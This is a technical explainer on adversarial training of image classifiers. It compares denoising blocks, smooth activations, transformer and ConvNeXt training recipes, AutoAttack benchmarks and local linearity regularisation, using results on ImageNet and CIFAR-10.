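Suppose a map has five positions and two features, fur and wall. Two positions on a cat have the values (3, 0), and two on the wall have (0, 3). The fifth is also on the wall, but an attack has changed its values from (0, 3) to (1, 3). If θ and φ leave the features unchanged, the fifth position gives about half the weight to itself, nearly all the rest to the other two wall positions, and less than 1% to each cat position. This lowers its false fur value from 1 to 0.52 and barely changes its wall value. However, the fur value would have fallen just as far if it had come from real fur, such as the tip of a tail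 in front of the wall.

The filter therefore sits inside a larger block that can restore lost detail:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

The matrix *W* is a *1×1 convolution*, which mixes the features at each position using the same learned weights everywhere. Adding back the original *x*ᵢ is called a *residual connection*. Training sets *W* and so determines how much of the filtered map is mixed into the original.

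The denoising block needs both its 1×1 convolution and its residual connection. When Xie and colleagues removed the convolution, accuracy after 100 attack steps fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. This is lower than the 39.2% that the plain ResNet-152 kept after 2,000 steps, so filters without this layer seem to make the network less robust. Without the residual connection, the training loss never decreased.

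### Gains from denoising

The main network was a ResNet-152 with a denoising block at the end of each of its four stages. In the random-target tests at 16/255, its accuracy was 55.7% after 10 attack steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. The 10-step and 2,000-step results were each a little over three points higher than those of the plain ResNet-152.

Adding blocks to a network also adds parameters, which could improve it whatever the blocks do. Xie and colleagues tested this with a "null" block that kept the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but had no filter. It has the same number of parameters as several of the filtering blocks, and it did worse than all of them against attacks of up to 100 steps. Adding four standard residual blocks, which also have no filter, helped less than adding any kind of denoising block. Extra parameters are therefore unlikely to be the main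 cause of the gain.

The choice of filter mattered less. A simpler non-local version, which weights each pair of positions by the plain dot product of their features, performed almost as well as the Gaussian one. Even averaging each 3 × 3 neighbourhood helped, although it blurs real detail.

The denoising network was also more accurate on unaltered images (65.3% against 62.3%). With ordinary training, the same blocks made no significant difference (79.1% against 78.9%), so their benefit seems specific to adversarial training. The two networks later performed equally well under the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues at 16/255, so the gain on unaltered images is better supported than the gain in robustness.

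Denoising also did well in black-box tests. A larger network with a denoising block after every residual block won a 2018 competition, correctly classifying 50.6% of images against all 48 attackers at ε = 32, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up. Under a 100-step white-box attack at 16/255, however, the winner's accuracy was 40.4%, about five points lower than that of the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks.

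### Smooth activations

A ResNet also contains *activation functions*, which transform each number between one convolution and the next. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a unit's input is −0.01, the gradient through that unit is zero, even though a tiny change to the image could make its output positive.

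This matters more in adversarial training, which needs gradients for the attack as well as for the weight updates. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replaced ReLU with functions whose slope changes gradually. One of these is parametric softplus:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right), \qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the curve looks much like ReLU, but its slope is 0.27 at −0.1, 0.5 at zero and 0.73 at 0.1. A unit whose input is just below zero now contributes to the gradient, so the attack can use it.

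To separate the two uses of the gradient, they first kept ReLU in the network and used the softplus slope only when computing gradients during training, so the finished network was still an ordinary ReLU ResNet-50. They trained with one attack step from a random start at ε = 4/255 and tested with 200 steps of PGD at the same ε.

| Change to the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
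| None (ReLU throughout) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth slope in the training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Smooth slope in the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth slope in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Softplus in the network itself | Almost unchanged | 38.7% |
| SiLU in the network itself | 69.7% | 42.3% |

The smooth slope makes the training attack somewhat stronger. A one-step test attack that used it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 48.7% to 48.0%. Training on these harder images added 1.5 points of robustness but lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Using the smooth slope in the weight updates added 2.8 points of robustness and also raised clean accuracy. Better attacks therefore explain only part of the improvement, apparently the smaller part.

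Training the ReLU network with more computation was a poor substitute for changing the network. A second attack step in training added only 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

SiLU, which multiplies *x* by a smooth function rising from 0 to 1, is smoother than ReLU but also gives non-zero outputs for negative inputs. As a control, Xie, Tan and colleagues designed a smooth function that is exactly zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, an activation function that is smooth only when its parameter is set to 1. Robust accuracy fell steadily from 41.1% to 33.2% as they raised the parameter from 1 to 2. A variant that is smooth at every setting lost at most half a percentage point over the same range. These results are good evidence that smoothness itself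 improves robustness on ImageNet.

A smoother network should also be easier to test, because its gradients guide the attacker better. The SiLU network's accuracy was 48.7% after 5 attack steps, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200, so the search had nearly converged. At ε = 16/255, the attack defeated the network completely. Not all smooth activations helped on CIFAR-10, where softplus raised robustness by 2.3 points but SiLU and ELU lowered it.

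### A different standard test

Later ImageNet results mostly use AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of defences, helped to make this the standard. It uses AutoAttack because a large study had found that the attack lowered almost all the robustness figures defenders had published.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. The first two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other targets particular wrong classes with a loss that does not change when all the logits shrink by the same factor. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that tries random changes to square regions.

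These scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones at 16/255. For example, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* that the denoising ResNet-152 kept 55.7% accuracy under the ten-step targeted attack at 16/255, but only 41.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The second test allowed only a quarter as much change to each pixel, but the score was lower because AutoAttack is untargeted and searches more thoroughly. A modern network that scores 50% under AutoAttack at 4/255 may therefore be much better or worse than the denoising network at 16/255.

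A network also has an advantage when tested at the ε it was trained with. In the same study, a plain ResNet-152 trained at 4/255 scored 46.7% at that ε, beating the denoising network. At 8/255 the denoising network did better, presumably because it was trained at 16/255.

Even scores from the same attack can differ slightly when the test images differ. *RobustBench* supplies a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet images, whereas Liu and colleagues used 1,000, which more than doubles the margin of error.

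### XCiT and the light recipe

A *vision transformer* (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each patch with a weighted average over all the patches, much as the Gaussian filter does in a denoising block. Transformers had overtaken ResNets in ordinary ImageNet classification, but early attempts to train them adversarially gave disappointing results. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) suspected that the training recipe was the cause.

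They worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches. The usual recipe for transformers relies on *heavy augmentation*, which blends pairs of training images, pastes part of one into another, applies random distortions and blanks out rectangles. With this recipe, the small XCiT-S12 kept only 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 with GELU, another smooth activation, kept 35.5%.

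The table shows what happened when they changed the recipe one step at a time on the full ImageNet training set.

| XCiT-S12 recipe | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + ε rises gradually over the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + only crops, flips and colour changes | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + ten times the weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

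*Weight decay* pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every update. Dropping the heavy augmentation gave most of the improvement. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial images already make training so hard that further distortions use up the network's capacity without a matching benefit. With ordinary training, however, XCiT-S12 did better with the usual recipe, at 80.5% against 79.0%.

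The light recipe also helped ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several design features from transformers. Its smallest version, ConvNeXt-T, failed to train with heavy augmentation but reached 44.4% with the light recipe, 2.7 points more than XCiT-S12, which is about the same size.

Most of these networks were trained with a single attack step. That was enough for XCiT-S12 and the medium XCiT-M12, which reached 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the largest version, XCiT-L12, reached only 43.8%. XCiT-L12 was slightly more accurate than XCiT-M12 under a ten-step PGD attack (52.2% against 51.5%) but less accurate under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks (46.1% against 47.6%). When Debenedetti and colleagues retrained XCiT-L12 with two attack steps, its AutoAttack accuracy rose to 47.6%, above that of the medium network.

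The single-step training attack had evidently become too weak for the largest network. This looks like a mild form of the failure that ruined the one-step networks of 2016, and the ten-step test did not detect it.

AutoAttack seems to work properly on XCiT. Of the 5,000 test images, the model still classified 2,345 correctly after both versions of APGD. FAB then caused one more error, and Square, a black-box attack, caused none. If masked gradients had kept the gradient-based attacks from finding many adversarial images, Square would probably have found some. Accuracy also fell smoothly as ε grew and reached about zero at 16/255.

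*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a second study of transformer recipes from the same year, reached partly opposite conclusions. It found that starting from ordinary pre-trained weights was necessary, that some heavy augmentation helped and that longer training did not. Most of its tests used CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, both at 8/255. Without a cap on the size of the gradient in each weight update, two of the three transformers ended at 10% accuracy on both datasets, the rate expected from guessing. On full ImageNet, the study's recipe brought Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, to 38.6% accuracy under AutoAttack.

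### An ablation with convolutional stems

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) separates these influences most clearly. It varied one part of the architecture, the *stem*, which turns pixels into the first set of features. A ViT normally does this in one operation on separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and a ConvNeXt on patches of 4 × 4. A *convolutional stem* instead shrinks the image gradually with several small overlapping convolutions, and adds very few parameters.

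They also changed the training recipe in three stages. The original recipe used random initial weights, light augmentation and 50 epochs of adversarial training with two attack steps. They first replaced the random weights with those of a network trained normally on the same ImageNet images, then added heavy augmentation, and finally lengthened adversarial training to 300 epochs. The table gives accuracy at 4/255, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

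| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + ordinary pre-training | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Pre-training helped every network and helped the transformers most. One likely reason is that adversarial training from random weights is a hard optimisation problem that sometimes fails outright, and starting from a network that already classifies clean images makes it easier. Some of the gain may come from the many extra passes over the images during pre-training. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset, gave no further benefit.

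Heavy augmentation added about five points to the ConvNeXts and nothing to the ViTs, at least within 50 epochs. The longer schedule then added about four to five points to the ViTs and two to the ConvNeXts. Singh and colleagues argue that harder training images need more training time, especially for transformers. They tested the longer schedule only after adding the augmentation, so the table does not show what it would have done without it.

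A convolutional stem gave ViT-S a lasting gain of 4.1 points. The gain was under a point for ConvNeXt-T and, after 50 epochs, practically zero for the larger ConvNeXt-B (54.38% against 54.34%). The stem mattered much more for attacks not used in training. When Singh and colleagues limited the straight-line (ℓ2) size of the perturbation instead of the change to each value, the stem raised accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% for a ConvNeXt-T trained from random weights, though they do not know why.

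Together, the three recipe changes added 11 to 14 points, more than the difference between any two networks in the same row. Which network does better can also depend on the recipe, so a comparison of two architectures under a single recipe could have favored either one. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 3.2 points in the first row, trails it by 2.1 in the second, and leads by 1.4 in the last.

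The number of training attack steps had a smaller effect. When trained for 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T with the new stem scored 46.4% after one-step training and 47.5% after two-step training. A third step added 0.7 points for the 300-epoch version and 0.14 points for ConvNeXt-B.

All the networks trained on images of 224 × 224 pixels, and Singh and colleagues then tested them on enlarged images. Surprisingly, ConvNeXt-B with the new stem improved from 56.1% to 57.3% under AutoAttack at 256 × 256, and its clean accuracy rose by a point. The better view of the object evidently outweighed the attacker's advantage of having more pixel values to change. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, however, enlarging the images to 320 × 320 lowered accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%.

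After a short extra round of training at 8/255, a version of the same network reached 33.2% robust accuracy at that ε, with 71.7% clean accuracy. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 28.7%, from an XCiT-L trained at 8/255 from the start. Robustness thus falls quickly as ε grows, even at half the 16/255 used in the earlier tests.

### ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L

Liu and colleagues trained larger networks as part of ARES-Bench, a comparison of 55 ImageNet classifiers. They trained against a three-step attack at 4/255. ConvNeXt-L reached 78.8% clean accuracy and 60.1% under AutoAttack, and Swin-L reached 79.7% and 62.3%. The table compares them with the best networks from the two earlier studies.

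| Network | Trained by | Parameters | Attack steps, epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 104 million | 2, 110 | 73.8% | 47.6% | 5,000 |
| ViT-B, conv. stem | Singh and colleagues | 87 million | 2, 250 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 5,000 |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | Singh and colleagues | 89 million | 3, 250 | 75.2% | 56.3% | 5,000 |
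| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 198 million | 3, 300 | 78.8% | 60.1% | 1,000 |
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 197 million | 3, 300 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 1,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are probably slightly too high because of the smaller test set. Liu and colleagues measured 57.3% for their Swin-B and 56.8% for their ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues list the same two networks about a point lower, at 56.2% and 55.8%, on the 5,000 *RobustBench* images.

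Swin beat ConvNeXt at all three sizes Liu and colleagues trained, by 1.3, 0.5 and 2.2 points from smallest to largest. These leads are small for a test of 1,000 images, and all three were measured on the same images. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can be nearly as robust as transformers. They credit design features the two families now share, such as cutting the input into patches and using fewer activation and normalisation layers.

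Their own ablation again shows how much the training recipe matters. A Swin-S trained without any tricks scored 48.7% under AutoAttack. Adding random distortions raised this to 49.7%, then blending pairs of photographs raised it to 54.9%, softening the labels slightly to 55.4%, and averaging the weights over the course of training to 55.6%. The gain of 6.9 points is several times the gap between Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S. For Swin-B, scores vary even more between recipes, from 38.6% in Mo and colleagues' work to more than 56%.

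Heavy augmentation made ConvNeXt-T training fail and hurt XCiT-S12 when Debenedetti and colleagues trained from random weights for about 110 epochs. It helped ConvNeXt-T and Swin-S in two other studies, in which Singh and colleagues started from pre-trained weights and Liu and colleagues trained for longer. Heavy augmentation probably helps only when the network has good initial weights or enough training time. Singh and colleagues' results directly support the first condition, since their ConvNeXt training also failed when they combined heavy augmentation with random weights.

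Weight decay may follow a similar pattern. A large value added three points to XCiT-S12, which was trained with only light augmentation, but lowered Swin-S by up to 1.7 points with heavy augmentation. Weight decay and augmentation both reduce overfitting, and using both at full strength may constrain the network too much.

Pre-training seems to save time more than it raises the final score. Singh and colleagues saw gains of 4.5 to 10 points from it with 50 epochs of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues, who trained for longer, got 57.4% for a Swin-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and 57.3% without pre-training, although the pre-trained network reached a competitive score by epoch 100. The kind of pre-training also matters. A ViT-B that started from the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, ended at 42.8%, against 49.7% from random weights.

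ARES-Bench gives weaker evidence on whether modern networks are better than ResNets. ConvNeXt-S beat ResNet-152 by 54.3% to 46.7%, with slightly fewer parameters. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the benchmark's ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, a different optimizer and weaker augmentation than its ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. If its ResNet-152 was trained the same way as the ResNet-101, part of the 7.6-point gap is due to training differences.

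### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Better training recipes have also raised the accuracy of older networks. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for robust training, reports a ResNet-50 whose accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 is 6.3 points higher than with free training and 8.7 points higher than with one-step training. Its clean accuracy is also higher, by 5.1 and 9.5 points respectively. All three models have the same architecture, so the gains come entirely from training.

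Many users will adapt an existing network to a small dataset instead of training on ImageNet from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained networks on six datasets with little training data. It fine-tuned each network with adversarial images at 4/255 and tested it on clean images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation and common faults such as blur. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best, despite the growing interest in transformers. When fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer, networks with adversarial pre-training clearly did best. The largest networks had about 90 million parameters, so the comparison does not cover networks as large as Swin-L.

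Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 30 ImageNet networks on the *RobustBench* leaderboard. They averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points below published figures for the same architectures with ordinary training, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. These pairs often differ in other parts of the training recipe too, so the average is only a rough estimate of the effect of adversarial training. For a closer comparison, Debenedetti and colleagues trained networks using their light recipe, with and without the attack. With the attack, XCiT-S12 lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and ConvNeXt-T lost 6.1.

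Reznik and colleagues confirmed the ARES-Bench scores of four networks, including ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, on the original 1,000 images. To test whether such networks classify pictures as people do, they then used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four networks gave conflicting labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

Each network agreed with people about half the time on the pictures designed to set it against another. The design forces the average over the four networks to be 50%, because whenever one network of a pair matches a person's choice, the other must miss it. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A network's labels can therefore be stable within 4/255 of most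 photographs even when its boundaries between classes differ from people's.

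## Penalising a curved loss surface

Training with one or two attack steps takes little compute, but a network can make such a short attack fail by curving its loss surface around each training image. Qin and colleagues proposed measuring this curvature and adding it to the training loss, a method they called *local linearity regularisation* (LLR). In 2019, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR kept 47% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong untargeted attack at ε = 4/255. This was about seven percentage points more than ordinary adversarial training achieved in the same tests, and training took a fifth of the time.

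### The size of the bend

Let ℓ(*x*) be the cross-entropy loss for the correct label of image *x*. The gradient at *x* gives a straight-line forecast of the loss at any altered image *x* + δ, namely ℓ(*x*) + δᵀ∇ℓ(*x*), where the last term multiplies each pixel change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. The error of that forecast is

$$g(\delta;x)=\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\,\big|$$

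and the *local linearity measure* is the largest error within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g(\delta;x)$$

The four-pixel cat picture from the earlier linear example shows what γ measures. Its loss for "cat" is 0.13. At ε = 16 levels, the change that turns the label into guacamole raises the loss to 1.63. The linear estimate from the gradient is a slight fall to 0.09, because guacamole starts with a probability of 0.6% and contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while dog, at 12%, falls further behind cat. The estimate is off by 1.54, and no other permitted change gives a larger error, so γ = 1.54. A single sign step from the original picture moves it towards dog, which raises the loss to only 0.51 and leaves the label as cat.

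The logits in this example are exactly linear, so all the curvature comes from softmax. A high γ therefore does not prove gradient masking. It does mean that the gradient at the photograph is a poor guide to the worst change, which is why short attacks fail.

### A bound and a training loss

The measure is useful for training because it limits how far an attack can raise the loss. For every permitted δ,

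$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

The proof adds and subtracts the forecast change on the left-hand side and then applies the triangle inequality:

$$\big|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)+\big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big]\big|\;\le\;|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|+g(\delta;x)$$

The bound follows because γ is the maximum of *g*. For the guacamole change, the loss rises by 1.50, which is below the bound of 0.04 + 1.54 = 1.58.

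Qin and colleagues turned the right-hand side into a penalty. Their training loss is the average over the training images of

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

where δ_LLR is the change with the largest forecast error, and λ and μ set the weights of the two penalties. To find δ_LLR, the program starts from a random point and runs a few steps of PGD on *g*. The first penalty flattens out bends and the second discourages a steep slope.

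This loss has no cross-entropy term for the altered image, and neither did the version of logit pairing that collapsed under a longer attack. But the linearity search maximises the same error that training then reduces, whereas logit pairing's search maximised a different quantity from the one it penalised. If the clean loss plus the bound stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for every permitted change, the correct class keeps more than half the probability and no attack within ε can succeed. In practice, a short search may underestimate γ, so a low training loss does not guarantee that attacks will fail.

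Two reviewers raised doubts about this step in reports published online by NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper. One pointed out that the bound requires the slope term to be small in every direction, while the training loss penalises it in only one. The other asked why minimising a bound should work better than minimising the adversarial loss itself. There would be little reason to expect this if the search for adversarial examples were perfect. The practical argument for the penalty is that it makes the loss surface easier to search, so a search that uses little compute finds more of the adversarial examples it should.

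In principle, γ can control the slope by itself, because cross-entropy is never negative. If one permitted change is forecast to raise the loss steeply, the opposite change is forecast to lower it by the same amount, but the true loss there cannot fall below zero. The slope term therefore cannot exceed ℓ(*x*) + γ, and the worst loss cannot exceed 2ℓ(*x*) + 2γ. Qin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through a quadratic approximation of the loss. However, training never brings ℓ(*x*) or γ to zero, and the slope penalty helped in their tests. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 under a multi-targeted attack and by 5.7 points on ImageNet under an untargeted one.

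### One or two steps on CIFAR-10

Before designing the penalty, Qin and colleagues measured γ during ordinary adversarial training of a Wide-ResNet (a ResNet with more features per layer) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It was around 10 with one or two PGD steps per image and around 0.1 with four or more. A γ of 10 is very large, since a loss of 10 means the correct class has a probability of about 0.005%. Accuracy under a multi-targeted attack was 0% after training with one or two steps, 45.9% with four and 46.1% with sixteen, so almost all of the improvement coincided with the drop in γ.

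They then trained slightly narrower networks with short searches, using either the adversarial loss or the linearity penalty. They set μ to zero, so the networks trained with the linearity penalty had only the penalty on γ.

| Training | Search steps | Clean accuracy | Strong untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0% | 0% |
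| Linearity penalty | 1 | 93.03% | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| Linearity penalty | 2 | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |

The two-step penalty came within two points of the sixteen-step adversarial training and had higher clean accuracy. Its values of γ on the test set resembled those after 20-step adversarial training. One step was too few even for the penalty, evidently because the loss surface could stay curved in places that a one-step search for γ missed, much as a one-step attack can miss other networks' adversarial images.

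The 0% rows overstate the case against short attacks in general, because Wong and colleagues later got one-step training with a random start to work at the same ε, provided the step was not too large. Qin and colleagues list a step size of 0.1 for their main training runs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 25.5 levels, enough to move any value across the whole permitted range. If the short runs used the same step size, it may explain part of the collapse. Even then, the penalty would have prevented collapse at that step size with only two steps.

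### Short attacks on a nearly linear loss

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, one sign step of size ε would find the worst possible change. When the loss is only nearly linear, γ limits how much that step can miss. The step maximises the forecast, and the forecast is wrong by at most γ at the point the step reaches and by at most γ at the true worst point, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\le\;\ell\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(x))\big)+2\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

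With γ at 0.1, a one-step attack is guaranteed to come within 0.2 of the highest loss, but with γ at 10 the guarantee is too loose to be useful. A short attack is therefore a better test of a linearity-trained network than of most others, provided that γ really is small. A defender who estimates γ with a short search may underestimate it, just as a short attack may underestimate the highest loss, so a long attack is still necessary as a check.

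Their larger, 40-layer CIFAR-10 networks behaved roughly as this predicts. The weak attack in the table takes 20 sign steps of ε/10, and the strong one takes 200 steps with 20 restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strong untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
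| Linearity penalty | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Ordinary adversarial training ranks first under both untargeted attacks and last under the multi-targeted one. Its accuracy drops 8.2 points between the weakest and the strongest attack, compared with 3.6 for the network trained with LLR. TRADES drops only 2.5 points without this penalty, so a small drop is not unique to LLR.

The lead over TRADES is the less secure result. One NeurIPS reviewer remained sceptical after the rebuttal because well-trained TRADES networks usually have a clean accuracy of about 84% to 85%. The TRADES baseline here had a higher figure, which suggests a setting that favoured clean images over robustness. These LLR networks also needed 10 to 15 search steps, so achieving the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not save much computation.

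### Three ImageNet networks

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues compared LLR with the plain and denoising ResNet-152s whose scores appeared earlier. The LLR networks share that basic design and faced the same 1,000 images, with attacks of 200 steps and 20 restarts. (Qin and colleagues also tried TRADES but got no competitive ImageNet network from it.)

| Training | ε | Search steps in training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted robust accuracy | Success rate, random target |
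|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, denoising blocks | 4/255 | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Linearity penalty | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial, denoising blocks | 16/255 | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Linearity penalty | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At 4/255, the penalty gave the best clean accuracy and the best untargeted accuracy. Its untargeted accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of adversarial training. This is a difference of 73 images in 1,000, too many to attribute to chance, and it stayed about the same as the attack grew stronger. The random-target test could not have shown this difference, because the attack succeeded on only four or five images for each network.

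A version trained without the slope penalty kept 41.3% accuracy under the untargeted attack, slightly more than the adversarially trained network. But the random-target attack succeeded on 19 of its images, compared with five for the adversarially trained network. The better choice therefore depends on whether a defender is worried about any mistake or about mistakes that produce a label the attacker chose.

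At 16/255 the advantage disappears. The LLR network has the lowest untargeted accuracy, though only by a few images, and the random-target attack succeeds against it most often. It also gets about half the clean images wrong. It ranks narrowly first when robust accuracy is divided by clean accuracy, keeping 11.9% of the images it originally got right, against 11.2% for the denoising network and 9.8% for the plain one. The gaps in untargeted accuracy are too small to support a ranking by either measure. The 13-point loss of clean accuracy relative to the plain network is the clearer result.

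The training settings may be part of the cause. The paper's appendix lists 55 epochs of training at 16/255, with ε rising over 90 epochs. If both numbers are right, training ended before ε reached 16/255.

Qin and colleagues suspected that 16/255 is too large because of altered images such as a photograph of a bobsled, in which the attack removed the kerb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, disagreed after attacking nine random ImageNet pictures at the same ε. They found the changes visible but not enough to alter what a person would call the object, and expected that much higher robustness was still possible. Nine pictures are too few to settle this, but if they are typical, the scores of 6% to 8% are mainly due to weaknesses in the networks.

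The comparison leaves out the multi-targeted attack, which changed the ranking on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues found that at 16/255 this attack erased the denoising network's small lead over the plain one. Their third network had a clean accuracy of 51.4%, close to the LLR network's 51.2%, but they describe it as adversarially trained, so its score cannot be used as LLR's. The 47% at 4/255 is an upper bound from an untargeted attack only. If the CIFAR-10 pattern held on ImageNet, a multi-targeted attack would lower all three scores and widen LLR's lead, but this is a guess.

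### The speed-up and the cost

In 2019, Qin and colleagues reported 47% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 under a strong untargeted white-box attack, the best result at the time. This no longer looks like evidence that the penalty is necessary, because Liu and colleagues later measured 46.7% for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-152 at the same ε under AutoAttack, which is usually a harder test. Newer designs have passed 60%.

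The fivefold speed-up also depends on its baseline. On 128 of Google's TPUv3 cores, 110 epochs took 7 hours with the two-step penalty and 36 hours with 30-step adversarial training. If only search steps and weight updates took time, the ratio would have been about ten to one. Computing the penalty probably accounts for much of the difference. The penalty contains a gradient with respect to the pixels, and reducing it requires differentiating that gradient again with respect to the weights, which is called *double backpropagation*. Abad Rocamora and colleagues estimate that methods that need it take about three times as much computation as one-step adversarial training. LLR was therefore fast compared with 30-step training, but hardly fast compared with the two- or three-step training used for many later ImageNet networks.

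The penalty has other drawbacks. The argument depends on a smooth loss, so the networks used softplus instead of ReLU, and Xie, Tan and colleagues later found that this change alone can add several points of robustness. The baselines at 4/255 probably used softplus too, since Qin and colleagues specify it for their ImageNet design in general. The penalty's weights, λ and μ, also need tuning. The ImageNet runs used λ = 3 with μ = 6 at 4/255 and μ = 9 at 16/255, while the CIFAR-10 runs used λ = 4 and μ = 3.

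### What later methods kept

Most later work kept the idea of a nearly linear loss but used it to stabilise one-step adversarial training, which put attacked images back into the loss. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) linked catastrophic overfitting to a sudden loss of linearity. In a network with a single convolutional layer, setting one filter to zero after the collapse raised the agreement between nearby gradients from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its earlier value. The paper's method, GradAlign, penalises disagreement between the gradients at the image and at a random point nearby, without searching for the worst point. It still needs double backpropagation. Li and Yu kept a penalty of almost the same form as γ, but added it to the loss on one-step adversarial images and also used it to choose those images.

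Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed the gradient from the penalty altogether. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points *a* and *b* from the permitted range and a random number α between 0 and 1, and penalises

$$\big|\,\ell\big((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(a)-\alpha\,\ell(b)\,\big|^2$$

The ELLE penalty is zero when the loss changes linearly between two points, because the loss at the point in between then equals the weighted average of the losses at the ends. Calculating the penalty takes only three more forward passes per image, but it uses extra memory. On CIFAR-10, training took 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for plain one-step training and 15.9 for GradAlign. At 8/255, ELLE with an adaptive weight reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.7% for GradAlign and 47.0% for ten-step PGD training. A version of LLR reached 42.2%, but it did not test the original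 method because it used random points instead of a search and had no slope penalty.

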